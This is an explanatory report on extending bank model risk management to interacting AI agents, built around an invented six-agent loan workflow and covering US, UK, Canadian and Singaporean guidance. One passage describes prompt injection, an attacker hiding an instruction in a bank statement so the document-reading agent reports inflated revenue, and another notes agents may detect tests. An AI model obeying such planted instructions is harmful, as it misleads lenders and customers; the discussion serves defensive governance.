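# Applying bank model risk management to interacting AI agents

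## How banks manage model risk, and how interacting agents differ from models

Model risk management is the set of policies and checks by which a bank limits losses from models that are wrong or wrongly used. A model here is a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. More recently, banks have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of steps, using software tools, towards a goal that someone gave them. An agent can read a loan file, query a database, write to the applicant and send money. Some banks now link several agents so that one passes its work to the next. Model risk management is the obvious place to look for a way to govern these linked agents.

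### Why banks govern models

A bank that lends to ten thousand businesses cannot study each of them at length, so it relies on models to sort applicants, price loans and calculate how much capital to hold against losses. An error in one model then affects every loan that depends on it. In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance that dealt mainly with testing models. Capital rules based on the work of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body, later gave banks further reason to build and rely on models.

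On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC published broader guidance, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which covers how banks build, use, test and oversee models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies wrote that they drew on "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years", a period that includes the financial crisis of 2007–09. They replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 in April 2026. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that SR 26-2 leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope.

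Under the 2011 definition, a model is a quantitative method that processes data into quantitative estimates, and it has three components: input, processing and reporting. In a credit-scoring model for small businesses, for example, the input component collects a firm's revenue, debts and repayment record. The processing component applies a statistical formula, and the reporting component presents the resulting probability of default, say 3%, in a form that a loan officer can use. The inputs may be judgements, such as an expert's opinion of the firm's managers, as long as the output is a quantity. The agencies covered methods outside the definition only in a footnote, where they asked banks to keep those methods under a rigorous control process too.

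The agencies gave two main reasons why a model can cost a bank money. First, the model may contain a basic error, made at any stage from design to installation, so that it gives 3% when the right figure is 6%. Second, a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as scoring start-ups with a formula fitted to firms with ten years of accounts. Misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies an old model to a new product, or it can develop gradually as customers and markets change while the model stays the same.

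### The four practices and the three lines of defence

Four practices cover much of what the agencies asked for. The first is keeping a model inventory, a record of every model the bank uses, with its owner, purpose, limits and status. The agencies also wanted the inventory to include models under development and those recently retired, and wanted one named party to maintain a firm-wide list even where each business line has its own. Each entry lists the sources of the model's inputs, any other models inside it, the restrictions on its use, and the dates of its last update and of past and planned tests. A variation of a model that needs separate testing gets its own entry.

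Independent validation is the testing of a model by people who did not build it and do not profit from its use. Validators look at the design first, and ask whether the theory, the data and the assumptions suit the purpose. They vary the inputs, one at a time and several together, to see whether small changes produce large swings, and they push inputs to extremes to find where the model stops working. They also compare the model's estimates with what happened, over a period that the developers did not use in building it. This last check is back-testing, and it is worth seeing in numbers. Suppose the scoring model gave 1,000 firms a 3% chance of default within a year. About 30 of them should default. If defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the count is

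$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 5.4,$$

so anything from about 19 to 41 defaults is consistent with the estimate at the usual 95% level, and 55 defaults would be a reason to look for a fault. (Defaults are not really independent, since a recession hits many firms at once, and a careful validator would allow for a wider range.) A model with serious deficiencies should stay out of use, or operate under very tight constraints, until the bank has dealt with them. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, though a bank that cannot see the vendor's code has to lean more on varying the inputs and on comparison with other models.

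Validation is based on effective challenge, which the agencies called a guiding principle. Effective challenge is critical review by people with the competence, incentive and influence to get a model changed. An expert has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and no influence if nobody has to answer their reports. As a practical sign of influence, the agencies proposed a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. They welcomed criticism from a model's users but were wary of depending on it, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

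Ongoing monitoring checks that a model still works as intended after approval. The agencies classed it as part of validation, but it has a separate schedule, starting the day the model goes live. The bank should review each model at least once a year. Staff confirm that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the output with a benchmark, such as a rival model. They also count overrides, cases in which an employee ignored, altered or reversed the model's output, because a high rate is often a sign that the model needs rebuilding.

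Banks commonly divide this work among three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that uses the model, which owns it and is responsible for its performance. The second line is the risk-control staff, who organise validation, set limits and can restrict a model's use. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. SR 11-7 describes this division of labour but does not use the phrase "three lines of defence". Repeating the validation is not the auditors' job, and an auditor who has helped validate models should not assess the overall framework.

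### What the practices take for granted

A test of a model in March is evidence about the model in September only if the model has not changed since. The agencies therefore wanted banks to let only approved people change the code, log every change, and validate the model again after a material change. These controls depend on the model being a fixed object with a known version.

Back-testing requires an estimate that a validator can compare with the outcome. In focusing on overrides, usage limits and clear reports, the agencies assume that a person or process acts on a model's output before it has consequences. For example, a 3% probability of default affects lending only when a loan officer, or a cut-off rule that the bank wrote, acts on it. To list a model in an inventory, staff must be able to tell where it stops, what goes into it and what comes out.

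Sharma (2026), a leader of model risk work at Citigroup, gives a similar list in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*: bounded scope, stable parameters, and decisions that staff can reconstruct afterwards. Sharma thinks that sound governance, independent validation and effective challenge still hold as principles. They are harder to apply now because banks must use them on systems whose behaviour can change materially between validations without formal redevelopment.

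The assumptions were never perfectly true of models either. Models feed other models, and the agencies told banks to evaluate how a model's results affect the models that use them. Some lenders decided applications by score, with no human involved. But the assumptions were true enough for a yearly review and one entry per model to make sense.

### How far banks had deployed agents by late 2026

Published figures on banks' use of agents often don't distinguish between agents that banks have announced, piloted, put into production or allowed to act unsupervised. In June 2025 Mousavizadeh and Ayles, who run Evident, a research firm that tracks AI at 50 large banks, judged in *Why agentic is so hard* (2025) that banks were "overpromising and underdelivering" on agents. Adoption has since grown. Nine of the 50 banks had documented agents in pilot or production in the first half of 2025, according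 to CIO Dive. By August 2026 more than half had at least one agentic tool in production, as Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported in *Agentic slowdown* (2026).

Agents' share of newly announced AI uses rose from 15% in the last quarter of 2025 to 31% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 17% in the second, according to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026). The share fell partly because the total grew. Banks announced 93 new uses in the second quarter, 45% more than in the first, while the number of new agentic tools fell from about 20 to about 16. Mousavizadeh and Ayles attribute the slowdown largely to ambition, because banks have moved from automating parts of a process to automating all of it, which takes longer. The mortgage process at Wells Fargo, for example, has roughly 1,100 steps. All these counts are based on public announcements, and Evident found a disclosed result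 for only 27% of the second quarter's new uses.

Surveys can pick up agents that banks do not advertise, but their results depend on what respondents take "agent" to mean. A June 2026 KPMG survey found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). In a global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarised in *An eye on AI in financial services*, over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage.

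The UK figure is far higher. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It found that 80% of respondents had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they were reporting on themselves. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms use AI of any kind. If both figures are right, nearly every firm with AI said it had agents, which suggests a generous definition. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend taking adoption claims with "a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition. The 2% figure is probably more useful, since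 it concerns what firms allow their agents to do.

None of these figures measures how many loans or payments agents handled, or how often agents worked together. Some agents do work together. In 2025 JPMorganChase had a tool called Ask David, in which a supervising agent planned how to answer a financial adviser's question and called on three specialist agents, one each to query databases, retrieve documents and run analytics. When the tool had low confidence in part of an answer, it brought in a human expert. Banks have since announced uses in lending, such as the end-to-end credit automation at Danske Bank in Evident's list for the second quarter of 2026.

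### A small-business loan handled by six agents

The following example is invented and goes further than most of what banks have disclosed. A bakery asks its bank for $80,000 to buy an oven. The owner's accounting software includes an AI agent that submits the application for the owner and answers questions about it. This is an external agent, one that deals with the bank but belongs to a customer or another firm. Inside the bank, five more agents handle the application.

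| Agent | Supplier | Foundation model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Vendor A | Vendor C's | Corresponds with the applicant or its agent, opens the file, asks for missing papers |
| Document reading | Vendor B | Another | Extracts revenue, debts and balances from tax returns and bank statements |
| Credit memo | The bank itself | Vendor C's | Runs the bank's scoring model and writes a memo that recommends an amount and terms |
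| Review | Vendor B | Vendor C's | Checks the memo against the file and the lending policy, then approves it, returns it or refers it to a loan officer |
| Payment | Vendor D | Another | Opens the loan account and releases the money |

A foundation model is the large general-purpose AI model that underlies an agent, and it usually comes from an outside developer. The bank chose vendor C's foundation model for its credit memo agent and only later learned that its intake and review agents, bought from two other companies, run on the same model. The same model therefore drafts the memo and checks it, even though the review agent carries vendor B's name and looks like a second opinion.

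A loan officer decides every application above $100,000. Below that amount, the review agent's approval releases the money unless the agent refers the file to a person. Buying AI systems from outside is common. In the UK survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网. Paying out loans with no person involved is unusual and would probably put this bank among the 2%.

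### Where the agents depart from the assumptions

All six are interacting agents, meaning two or more agents whose messages, shared data, shared tools or effects on one another jointly produce an outcome. Whether the bakery gets its oven, and on what terms, depends on all six.

At any moment, such a system is one configuration, a particular combination of agent versions, prompts (the standing instructions each agent receives), tools, permissions and links, so no single version number describes it. If each of the five bank agents has just two versions in use, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of versions, even before anyone edits a prompt or changes a permission. Vendor C can alter three of the five agents at once by updating its foundation model overnight, even if the bank changes none of its own code and the agents learn nothing while in use.

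Most of an agent's output is not an estimate either. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, describe agentic systems as AI models that "take consequential actions rather than only emitting predictions". The scoring model's 3% can be compared with the actual default rate, but there is no such figure to compare with the intake agent's email asking the bakery for another year's tax return. A validator can judge whether the email was accurate, fair and necessary, but has no equivalent of the range from 19 to 41 for judging conduct.

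The loan itself has an outcome, but it comes late. Mousavizadeh and Ayles quote Faraz Shafiq, the chief AI products and solutions officer at Wells Fargo, telling a conference that a bad credit decision may take five years to show. Scoring models have the same delay, but with agents, the configuration that approved the loans may have been out of use for years by the time borrowers default.

On the $80,000 loan, there is also no employee who checks the review agent's approval before the money is transferred. An alert loan officer may catch a model's wrong estimate before anyone acts on it, but a wrong payment has left the bank before an employee can see it. Employees therefore can't override the agents' output on these loans, so the bank loses overrides as one of the better warning signs in ongoing monitoring.

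The boundary is harder to draw for interacting agents than for a model that feeds another model. The scoring model passes a number in one direction, in a known field, whereas agents exchange text, and the receiving agent may treat a sentence as a fact, an opinion or an instruction. Agents can also send work back to earlier stages. The review agent can return the memo, the credit memo agent can query the document reader, and the intake agent can then reopen its correspondence with the bakery's agent. The bakery's agent affects the result as much as any of the others, but the bank cannot inspect it or stop its supplier from changing it.

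Composition, the joining of separately approved parts into one working system, can also create errors that testing each part alone would miss. Suppose the document reader finds revenue of $410,000 in the bakery's statements and adds a remark that one deposit of $90,000 may be the owner's own money. The memo template has no place for remarks, so the credit memo agent records only the $410,000. The review agent compares the memo with the extracted figure, finds that they match and approves. The payment agent sends the approved sum to the correct account, and the bank has now lent against revenue that may not exist. Each of the four agents might well pass if tested alone, because each did its own task correctly.

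This is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the combined system that tests of the separate parts did not show. Teams of people lose caveats in the same way. A tester could have found the fault beforehand only by giving the credit memo agent the document reader's actual output, including its remarks.

Some agents depart from the assumptions more than others. If vendor B freezes the document reader's version and the reader returns only figures, it is very much like an ordinary model, and a validator can check its figures against statements that people have read by hand. The payment agent is less like a model because it computes almost nothing but moves all the money.

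## Deciding whether agents come under model risk policy

Before a bank can list, rank or test its agents, it has to decide which of its policies applies to them. In the United States, this is largely up to the bank, because supervisors removed agents from their model risk guidance in April 2026 and have not issued a binding rule to cover them instead.

### What SR 26-2 covers

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13). They kept the core of the 2011 definition of a model but limited it to "complex" quantitative methods. They also explicitly excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this narrower definition first among the changes.

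A footnote to the definition excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices guide the controls on any tool the guidance does not cover. A bank therefore still has to control its agents, but it has to decide for itself which controls to use.

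In the bakery's loan, the scoring model that produces the 3% is still a model under SR 26-2. The guidance doesn't cover the $100,000 threshold above which a loan officer decides, because that is a simple rule. It also doesn't cover any of the bank's five agents, even the document reader. It is a little odd that the guidance applies to the number in the credit memo but not to the agent that runs the scoring model and writes a recommendation based on its result.

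The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may find it relevant if it has many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

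That exception may be wide. The American Banker essay on the questions that SR 26-2 leaves unanswered points out that SR 11-7 was guidance too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, nonetheless concluded that it was legally a rule. The essay's author expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its agents, and to cite safety and soundness as the reason. Examiners had already begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

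A bank can still choose to apply its model risk policy to agents, but the official guidance behind that policy is now looser. Reviews no longer have to be yearly, and their timing depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies kept effective challenge and also advised banks to assess risk in aggregate, including interactions among models and shared data, assumptions and methods. That advice fits the loan workflow well because three of the bakery's agents share vendor C's foundation model, even though the agencies excluded the workflow from the guidance.

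The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, mentions a plan to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. In mid-May the request was still only a plan, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) does not list it among the bulletins dated 24 April to 2 June, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee made a separate request. In its August response, the advocacy group Better Markets (2026) criticised the agencies for excluding generative and agentic AI. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general also want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies.

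### The OCC's framework for examiners

When the OCC adopted SR 26-2, it also withdrew the model risk booklet from its handbook for examiners, the staff who inspect banks. On 4 November 2026 it gave examiners a new framework in Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, including systems that do not surpass human ability. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

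The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. The table lists each component once, although the OCC places human review and cybersecurity under two pillars each. The questions in the last column use the bakery's loan as an example.

| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the payment agent send money for anything except an approved loan? |
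| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does it cost if the review agent approves a bad memo? |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who can stop a payment, and how quickly? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which employee answers for the whole workflow? |
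| Resilience | Operational resilience | Can staff process loans by hand if vendor C's model goes down? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside the project tried to make it fail? |

Model risk management is thus one component of sixteen. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC regards some of its principles as potentially useful for developing, validating and monitoring AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to account for factors such as the pace of change, reliance on models that a vendor keeps updating, and non-determinism (an AI system can give different outputs for the same input). Testing, vendor risk and independent challenge are separate components, under assurance.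 Under SR 11-7, one validation team would have dealt with much of this. A bank that copies the OCC's layout into its organisation chart could end up with four teams that each hold part of the evidence, so someone has to combine it.

The OCC suggests that a bank's inventory may document what an agent is for, what data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and "who or what may invoke it". The "what" can be another agent. The inventory may also connect these limits to the agent's owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring. A bank may use interdependencies, among other factors, to classify an agent's risk.

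Morrison Foerster discusses external agents under operational resilience, noting that a bank's arrangements for detecting, containing and recovering from failures may extend to those that interact through the bank's channels. Operational resilience is a sensible place to cover the bakery's accounting agent, because the bank cannot validate another firm's software but can limit what its messages can trigger and can cut the connection.

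A bank "may" do all of these things, but it doesn't have to. The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of risk a board is willing to accept). Still, a bank would be wise to prepare answers to the questions it knows its examiner may ask.

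The OCC supervises only federally chartered institutions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Two banks with the same five agents could therefore face different questions about them.

### Rules in the UK, Canada and Singapore

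In the UK, agents fit more easily within model risk rules. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so a written credit memo can count as an output, and it does not exclude generative or agentic AI. The PRA also wants banks to understand how their models depend on one another. However, it was thinking of models that feed other models, and did not discuss agents that question each other or send work back.

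Guideline E-23, issued by Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. A Canadian bank will then find it hard to argue that an agent is outside its model risk policy, although the guideline does not separately address agents that work together.

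Singapore has addressed AI as a separate subject. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and agents, with a twelve-month transition period after the guidelines are final. Two months later the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the country's technology and media regulator, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in any industry. Of these documents, the framework deals most directly with interacting agents, because it recommends testing them together as well as individually.

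Three of these authorities have issued written expectations for banks that can apply to agents, but the US agencies have not. Banks cannot tell from any of these rules how much of a method built for models will work on agents.

### What carries over from models to agents

Nagaraj and Lee, the two Federal Reserve staff members, work through that question practice by practice. They use two terms that are not in SR 11-7. An agent's blast radius is the amount of money or data, or the number of accounts, that one of its actions can reach. Containment means controls that limit an agent's actions or reverse them, such as permission limits, approvals, rollback and shutdown. The following table summarizes their comparison.

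| Bank practice | Counterpart for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | The same division among builders, risk staff and auditors | Yes |
| Model inventory | A register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius | Yes |
| Review of a model's design | Review of the agent's design and containment | Yes |
| Effective challenge | Red-teaming: independent attempts to make the agent fail | Partly, because attackers adapt |
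| Ongoing monitoring | Activity records and checks for a changed foundation model | Partly, because conditions shift and an agent may detect a test |
| An estimate as output | An action as output | No |
| Expected loss | Expected harm | In form, but its factors rise together |
| Reverse stress testing: starting from the bank's failure and working back to causes | The same search, starting from a catastrophic action | Yes, and it matters more |
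| Diversification across many loans | Spreading work across many agents | No, if they share a foundation model |
| Capital | Containment | No |

The practices that concern who does what carry over best. The row on expected loss needs some explanation. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money they would lose in a default, times the amount owed. If the bakery has a 3% chance of default and the bank would lose 40% of an $80,000 loan, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.40 × $80,000 = $960. Nagaraj and Lee replace the three factors with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius. If each step that an agent takes has a chance $h$ of being harmful, and the agent takes $T$ steps before a person looks at its work, the probability of at least one harmful action is

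$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

With $h$ = 0.1%, twenty steps give a probability of about 2.0%, and forty give about 3.9%. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, this growth is very slightly slower than proportional, although they describe it as faster. The bank can therefore halve the risk by having someone check the work twice as often, provided the check catches the error.

Nagaraj and Lee attribute the failures in the table to three differences between models and agents. One is that agents take actions rather than just produce estimates, so a validator has to ask how much an action affects and whether anyone can reverse it, instead of how wrong an estimate is. By that measure, the payment agent is the most dangerous of the five, although its task is the simplest. The OCC similarly says that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

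A recession can cause many borrowers to default together, but losses from agents can also come from attackers who study the bank's controls and look for a way around them. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a bank statement telling the document reader to report higher revenue, a technique known as prompt injection. Past losses are a poor guide to such attacks because attackers change their methods once a bank has blocked the old ones. A successful attack can also make a harmful action more likely, delay its discovery and widen its reach at the same time. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attacks triggered 3% of episodes but 98% of the worst 1%, and expected harm was 2.1 times what a calculation that treated these factors as independent would give. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the figures show how the effect works and are not estimates for any real bank.

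Fraudsters attacked banks long before agents existed, and fraud teams already revise their models as criminals adapt, so this difference is smaller than it looks. The comparison with recessions holds for credit scoring, but a bank that wants to govern agents may learn as much from its fraud department as from its credit modellers.

The last break is that nothing does for agents what capital does for loans. Capital is money that a bank holds so that it can absorb unexpected losses. If $\rho(X)$ is the capital that a position $X$ requires, then adding $m$ dollars of cash to the position lowers the requirement by exactly $m$:

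$$\rho(X+m)=\rho(X)-m.$$

Holding capital against losses works because both are measured in dollars, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and money received later can make up for money lost earlier. Harm from agents can lack all three properties. A misdirected payment, a leaked tax return and an unlawful refusal of credit have no common unit. Resources for containing one kind of harm may not help with another, since extra staff to review memos do not make a payment easier to reverse. And once a tax return is public, no reserve can make it private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a bank has to prevent irreversible harm by removing the agent's ability to take the action that would cause it.

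The claim is too strong for losses of money. Banks already hold capital against operational losses, including those from fraud and failed processes. If the payment agent sends $80,000 to a thief, the bank may be unable to reverse the payment, but it can absorb the loss. The argument works much better for leaked data and harm to customers. Insurance and vendor contracts also offer limited protection. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees, according to American Banker.

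### Where a bank could place its agents

Some practitioners would extend model risk management to agents. Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, advises banks to put their highest-risk AI through their existing model risk programme, including its validation, monitoring, change management and documentation. Where the programme fits poorly, for example because outputs vary or because someone else trained the foundation model and keeps updating it, he advises the bank to document the gap and the control that compensates for it. Meghji thinks that treating AI as a new category mostly produces a new committee, a new policy and eighteen months of consulting work. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can likewise use the tools they already have. The best reason for a bank to extend the programme is probably that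 its model validators already have the independence and standing that effective challenge requires.

The main objection is that agents cannot be fully validated. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) reports that practitioners find full validation before launch "nearly impossible" for these tools, because their behaviour changes after launch, their inputs shift, and users find purposes that the developers never considered. Strict validation may also make a bank less safe. The article's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. Attackers probably have similar tools, which they could use while the bank's defensive AI waits for a validation designed for loan-loss models. Before SR 26-2 appeared, Sharma, writing for the risk managers' association GARP (2026), had asked whether the definition of a model in SR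 11-7 could cover such systems.

"Nearly impossible" seems right for a general assistant that employees use as they like, but less convincing for the loan workflow, which has one purpose, a fixed set of tools and a limit of $100,000. Validators could learn a good deal by running it on several hundred old applications. The results would go out of date when vendor C updated its model, and the main danger is that a bank will keep citing them.

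Others would rely on the departments that already manage technology, operations and vendors. The American Banker essay on SR 26-2 argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that not replacing it is risky. Agents work as networks, so a flawed decision by one becomes an input to the next. The essay argues that every existing branch of governance, from procurement and records management to legal, compliance and audit, must update its assumptions, and that the bank must be able to name one person accountable for each agent.

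There is a good practical case for this. Technology staff control the permissions that could stop a wrong payment, and vendor managers negotiate the contracts that could oblige vendor C to announce an update (the agencies proposed new vendor-risk guidance in September 2026). Model validators usually control neither. But in the case of the $90,000 deposit that may have been the owner's own money, every system stayed up, no agent exceeded its permissions and all four vendors delivered what they had sold, so each department could truthfully report that its part was in order. Somebody still has to ask whether $410,000 was the right revenue figure, and in most banks that is a validator or a credit officer.

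Nagaraj and Lee favour governing whole populations of agents. They regard the single firm as the wrong level for managing the main risk, because many agents, in many banks, may run on the same foundation model and affect one another. The bakery's bank can find out that its own review agent runs on vendor C's model, but it can't easily find out how many other banks approve loans with the same model, and it has no power to make them choose another. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want limits on shared dependence before a failure occurs. Their paper is preliminary, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in it from real deployments, so a supervisor can't use it to decide where to set such a limit. A bank still needs a policy in the meantime.

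### The choice for the loan workflow

Suppose the bakery's bank is in the United States and must decide this before the five agents go live. The easiest option, which SR 26-2 permits, is to keep only the scoring model under model risk policy and make the technology and vendor-risk departments responsible for the agents. This suits the payment agent, because technology staff know how to guard against its likely failures: a wrong account, a wrong amount or a stolen credential. But it leaves the credit memo and review agents without an independent check on their judgement, though together they can lend up to $100,000 with no employee involved.

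The bank could instead enter each agent in the inventory as if it were a model and validate it separately. Examiners would recognise the paperwork, and the method would suit the document reader. Back-testing would not work for the payment agent, which produces no estimate to test. Worse, five good results would not reveal that the remark disappeared between the document reader and the memo.

A third possibility is to bring the workflow under model risk policy as a single item, with the five agents recorded as its parts. Validators would judge the resulting loans, the technology department would keep control of permissions and payments, and vendor managers would have to learn about updates in time. This is the most demanding option because an update by any of the four vendors could reopen the approval, and the validators would need colleagues who understand attacks on software. The bank would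 also have to give one executive authority over all three departments, or the arrangement would fail the first time they disagreed.

For this workflow the third choice seems justified, mainly because the money leaves before anyone at the bank has looked at the file. The bank could also change the workflow so that a loan officer has to approve every loan and has time to read the file properly. The agents would then be preparing a decision that a person makes. The bank could defend the first choice much more easily, though it would lose some of the savings that led it to buy the agents.

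## Building an inventory of agents and the links between them

If the bakery's bank brings its loan workflow under model risk policy, staff must enter the workflow in the inventory. SR 26-2 gives them little detail to follow, as the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC wrote only that an effective inventory has enough information to manage model risk "at the individual and aggregate levels". Singapore has gone further, with draft guidelines from its Monetary Authority that expect firms to keep firm-wide AI inventories, according to MLex (2025). The authority issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

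### What counts as one entry

A bank could list its foundation models, its agents, its workflows or its use cases, and each choice hides something different.

A list of foundation models is the shortest kind of inventory. Vendor C's model appears on it once, so staff can see how much depends on that vendor. But that single entry covers both the intake agent, which writes emails, and the review agent, whose approval releases money. These agents pose different risks because they have different tools and permissions, which the list leaves out.

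Listing the agents is the part of the inventory closest to what banks already do with models. The loan workflow would have five entries, each with a vendor and an owner. But no entry would describe what one agent passes to the next, such as the remark about the $90,000 deposit.

A single entry for the whole workflow solves that problem because it covers everything between the application and the payment. But it doesn't show whether other departments use the same agents. If the mortgage department also uses vendor B's document reader, one department could find a fault and the other might never hear about it. The entry also doesn't show when an agent has been replaced. Vendor A could rebuild the intake agent from scratch, and the entry would still read the same.

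A use case is broader still, for example "deciding small-business loans of up to $100,000". The OCC's framework often applies at this level. A bank may assess each use case before deployment and again after material changes, according to Morrison Foerster. The same use case could describe a loan officer with a spreadsheet or five agents with no loan officer, so a bank can tell very little about what could go wrong from the use case alone.

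The bank therefore probably needs entries at two levels. The upper level lists workflows, which are what the bank approves, and gives each one's use case as its stated purpose. The lower level lists the components, which change at different times and may serve several workflows. Nagaraj and Lee argue that foundation models, prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search should be inventory items in their own right, because a change to any of them spreads to every agent that uses it. When vendor C announces an update, staff can start at the entry for its model, follow the references to three agents, and find every workflow that needs another look.

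The drawback is the number of entries. The loan workflow needs one for itself, five for its agents, one for the scoring model and up to three for foundation models, not counting prompts and tools. Staff can maintain the upper level by hand, but the lower level will soon be out of date unless software fills in most of it.

### What an agent's entry needs

In *Recursive Governance* (2026), Narayanan and Nagaraj note that several facts in a normal model entry can change while an agent is in use. An employee can change the agent's purpose by editing a prompt, without changing any code, and the agent's inputs include whatever other agents send it. The entry therefore needs more fields, and the table shows them for the review agent.

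| Field | Example: the review agent |
|---|---|
| Foundation model and version | Vendor C's model, with the version number and the date vendor B disclosed it |
| Prompts | Vendor B's standing instructions, plus the bank's own summary of its lending policy |
| Tools | Read the loan file; search the lending policy; record a decision |
| Permissions | Approve loans of up to $100,000; no access to other customers' files |
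| Data sources | The memo, the extracted figures, the lending policy |
| Who may call it | The credit memo agent |
| What it may call | The credit memo agent, to return a memo; the payment agent, to release a loan; a loan officer, to refer a file |
| Owner | One named executive in small-business lending |
| Fallback | Loan officers review memos by hand |

The inventory should record both what each agent's login allows it to do and what the bank has authorised it to do, because the login often allows more. If the review agent's login also lets it edit the memo, the bank should either remove that access or explain why it is there.

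It helps to store a hash of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend comparing the approved hash with the one in use every time an agent in the top tier (the highest risk class) runs, and suspending the agent if they differ. Vendor B may refuse to reveal its prompt for commercial reasons, but it could still supply the hash. The bank could then tell when the prompt changed, though not how.

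The review agent's fallback field can't name another agent that runs on vendor C's model, because a failure of that model would stop the intake, credit memo and review agents together. The bank should also keep entries for retired configurations, even though SR 26-2, unlike SR 11-7, does not mention retired models. Staff will need those entries when a borrower defaults years after the loan.

### Recording the links as a graph

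Two of the fields list who may call an agent and what it may call. These links make the inventory a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). Each node is an agent, and each edge is a way one agent can affect another, either through a call or through some less obvious route.

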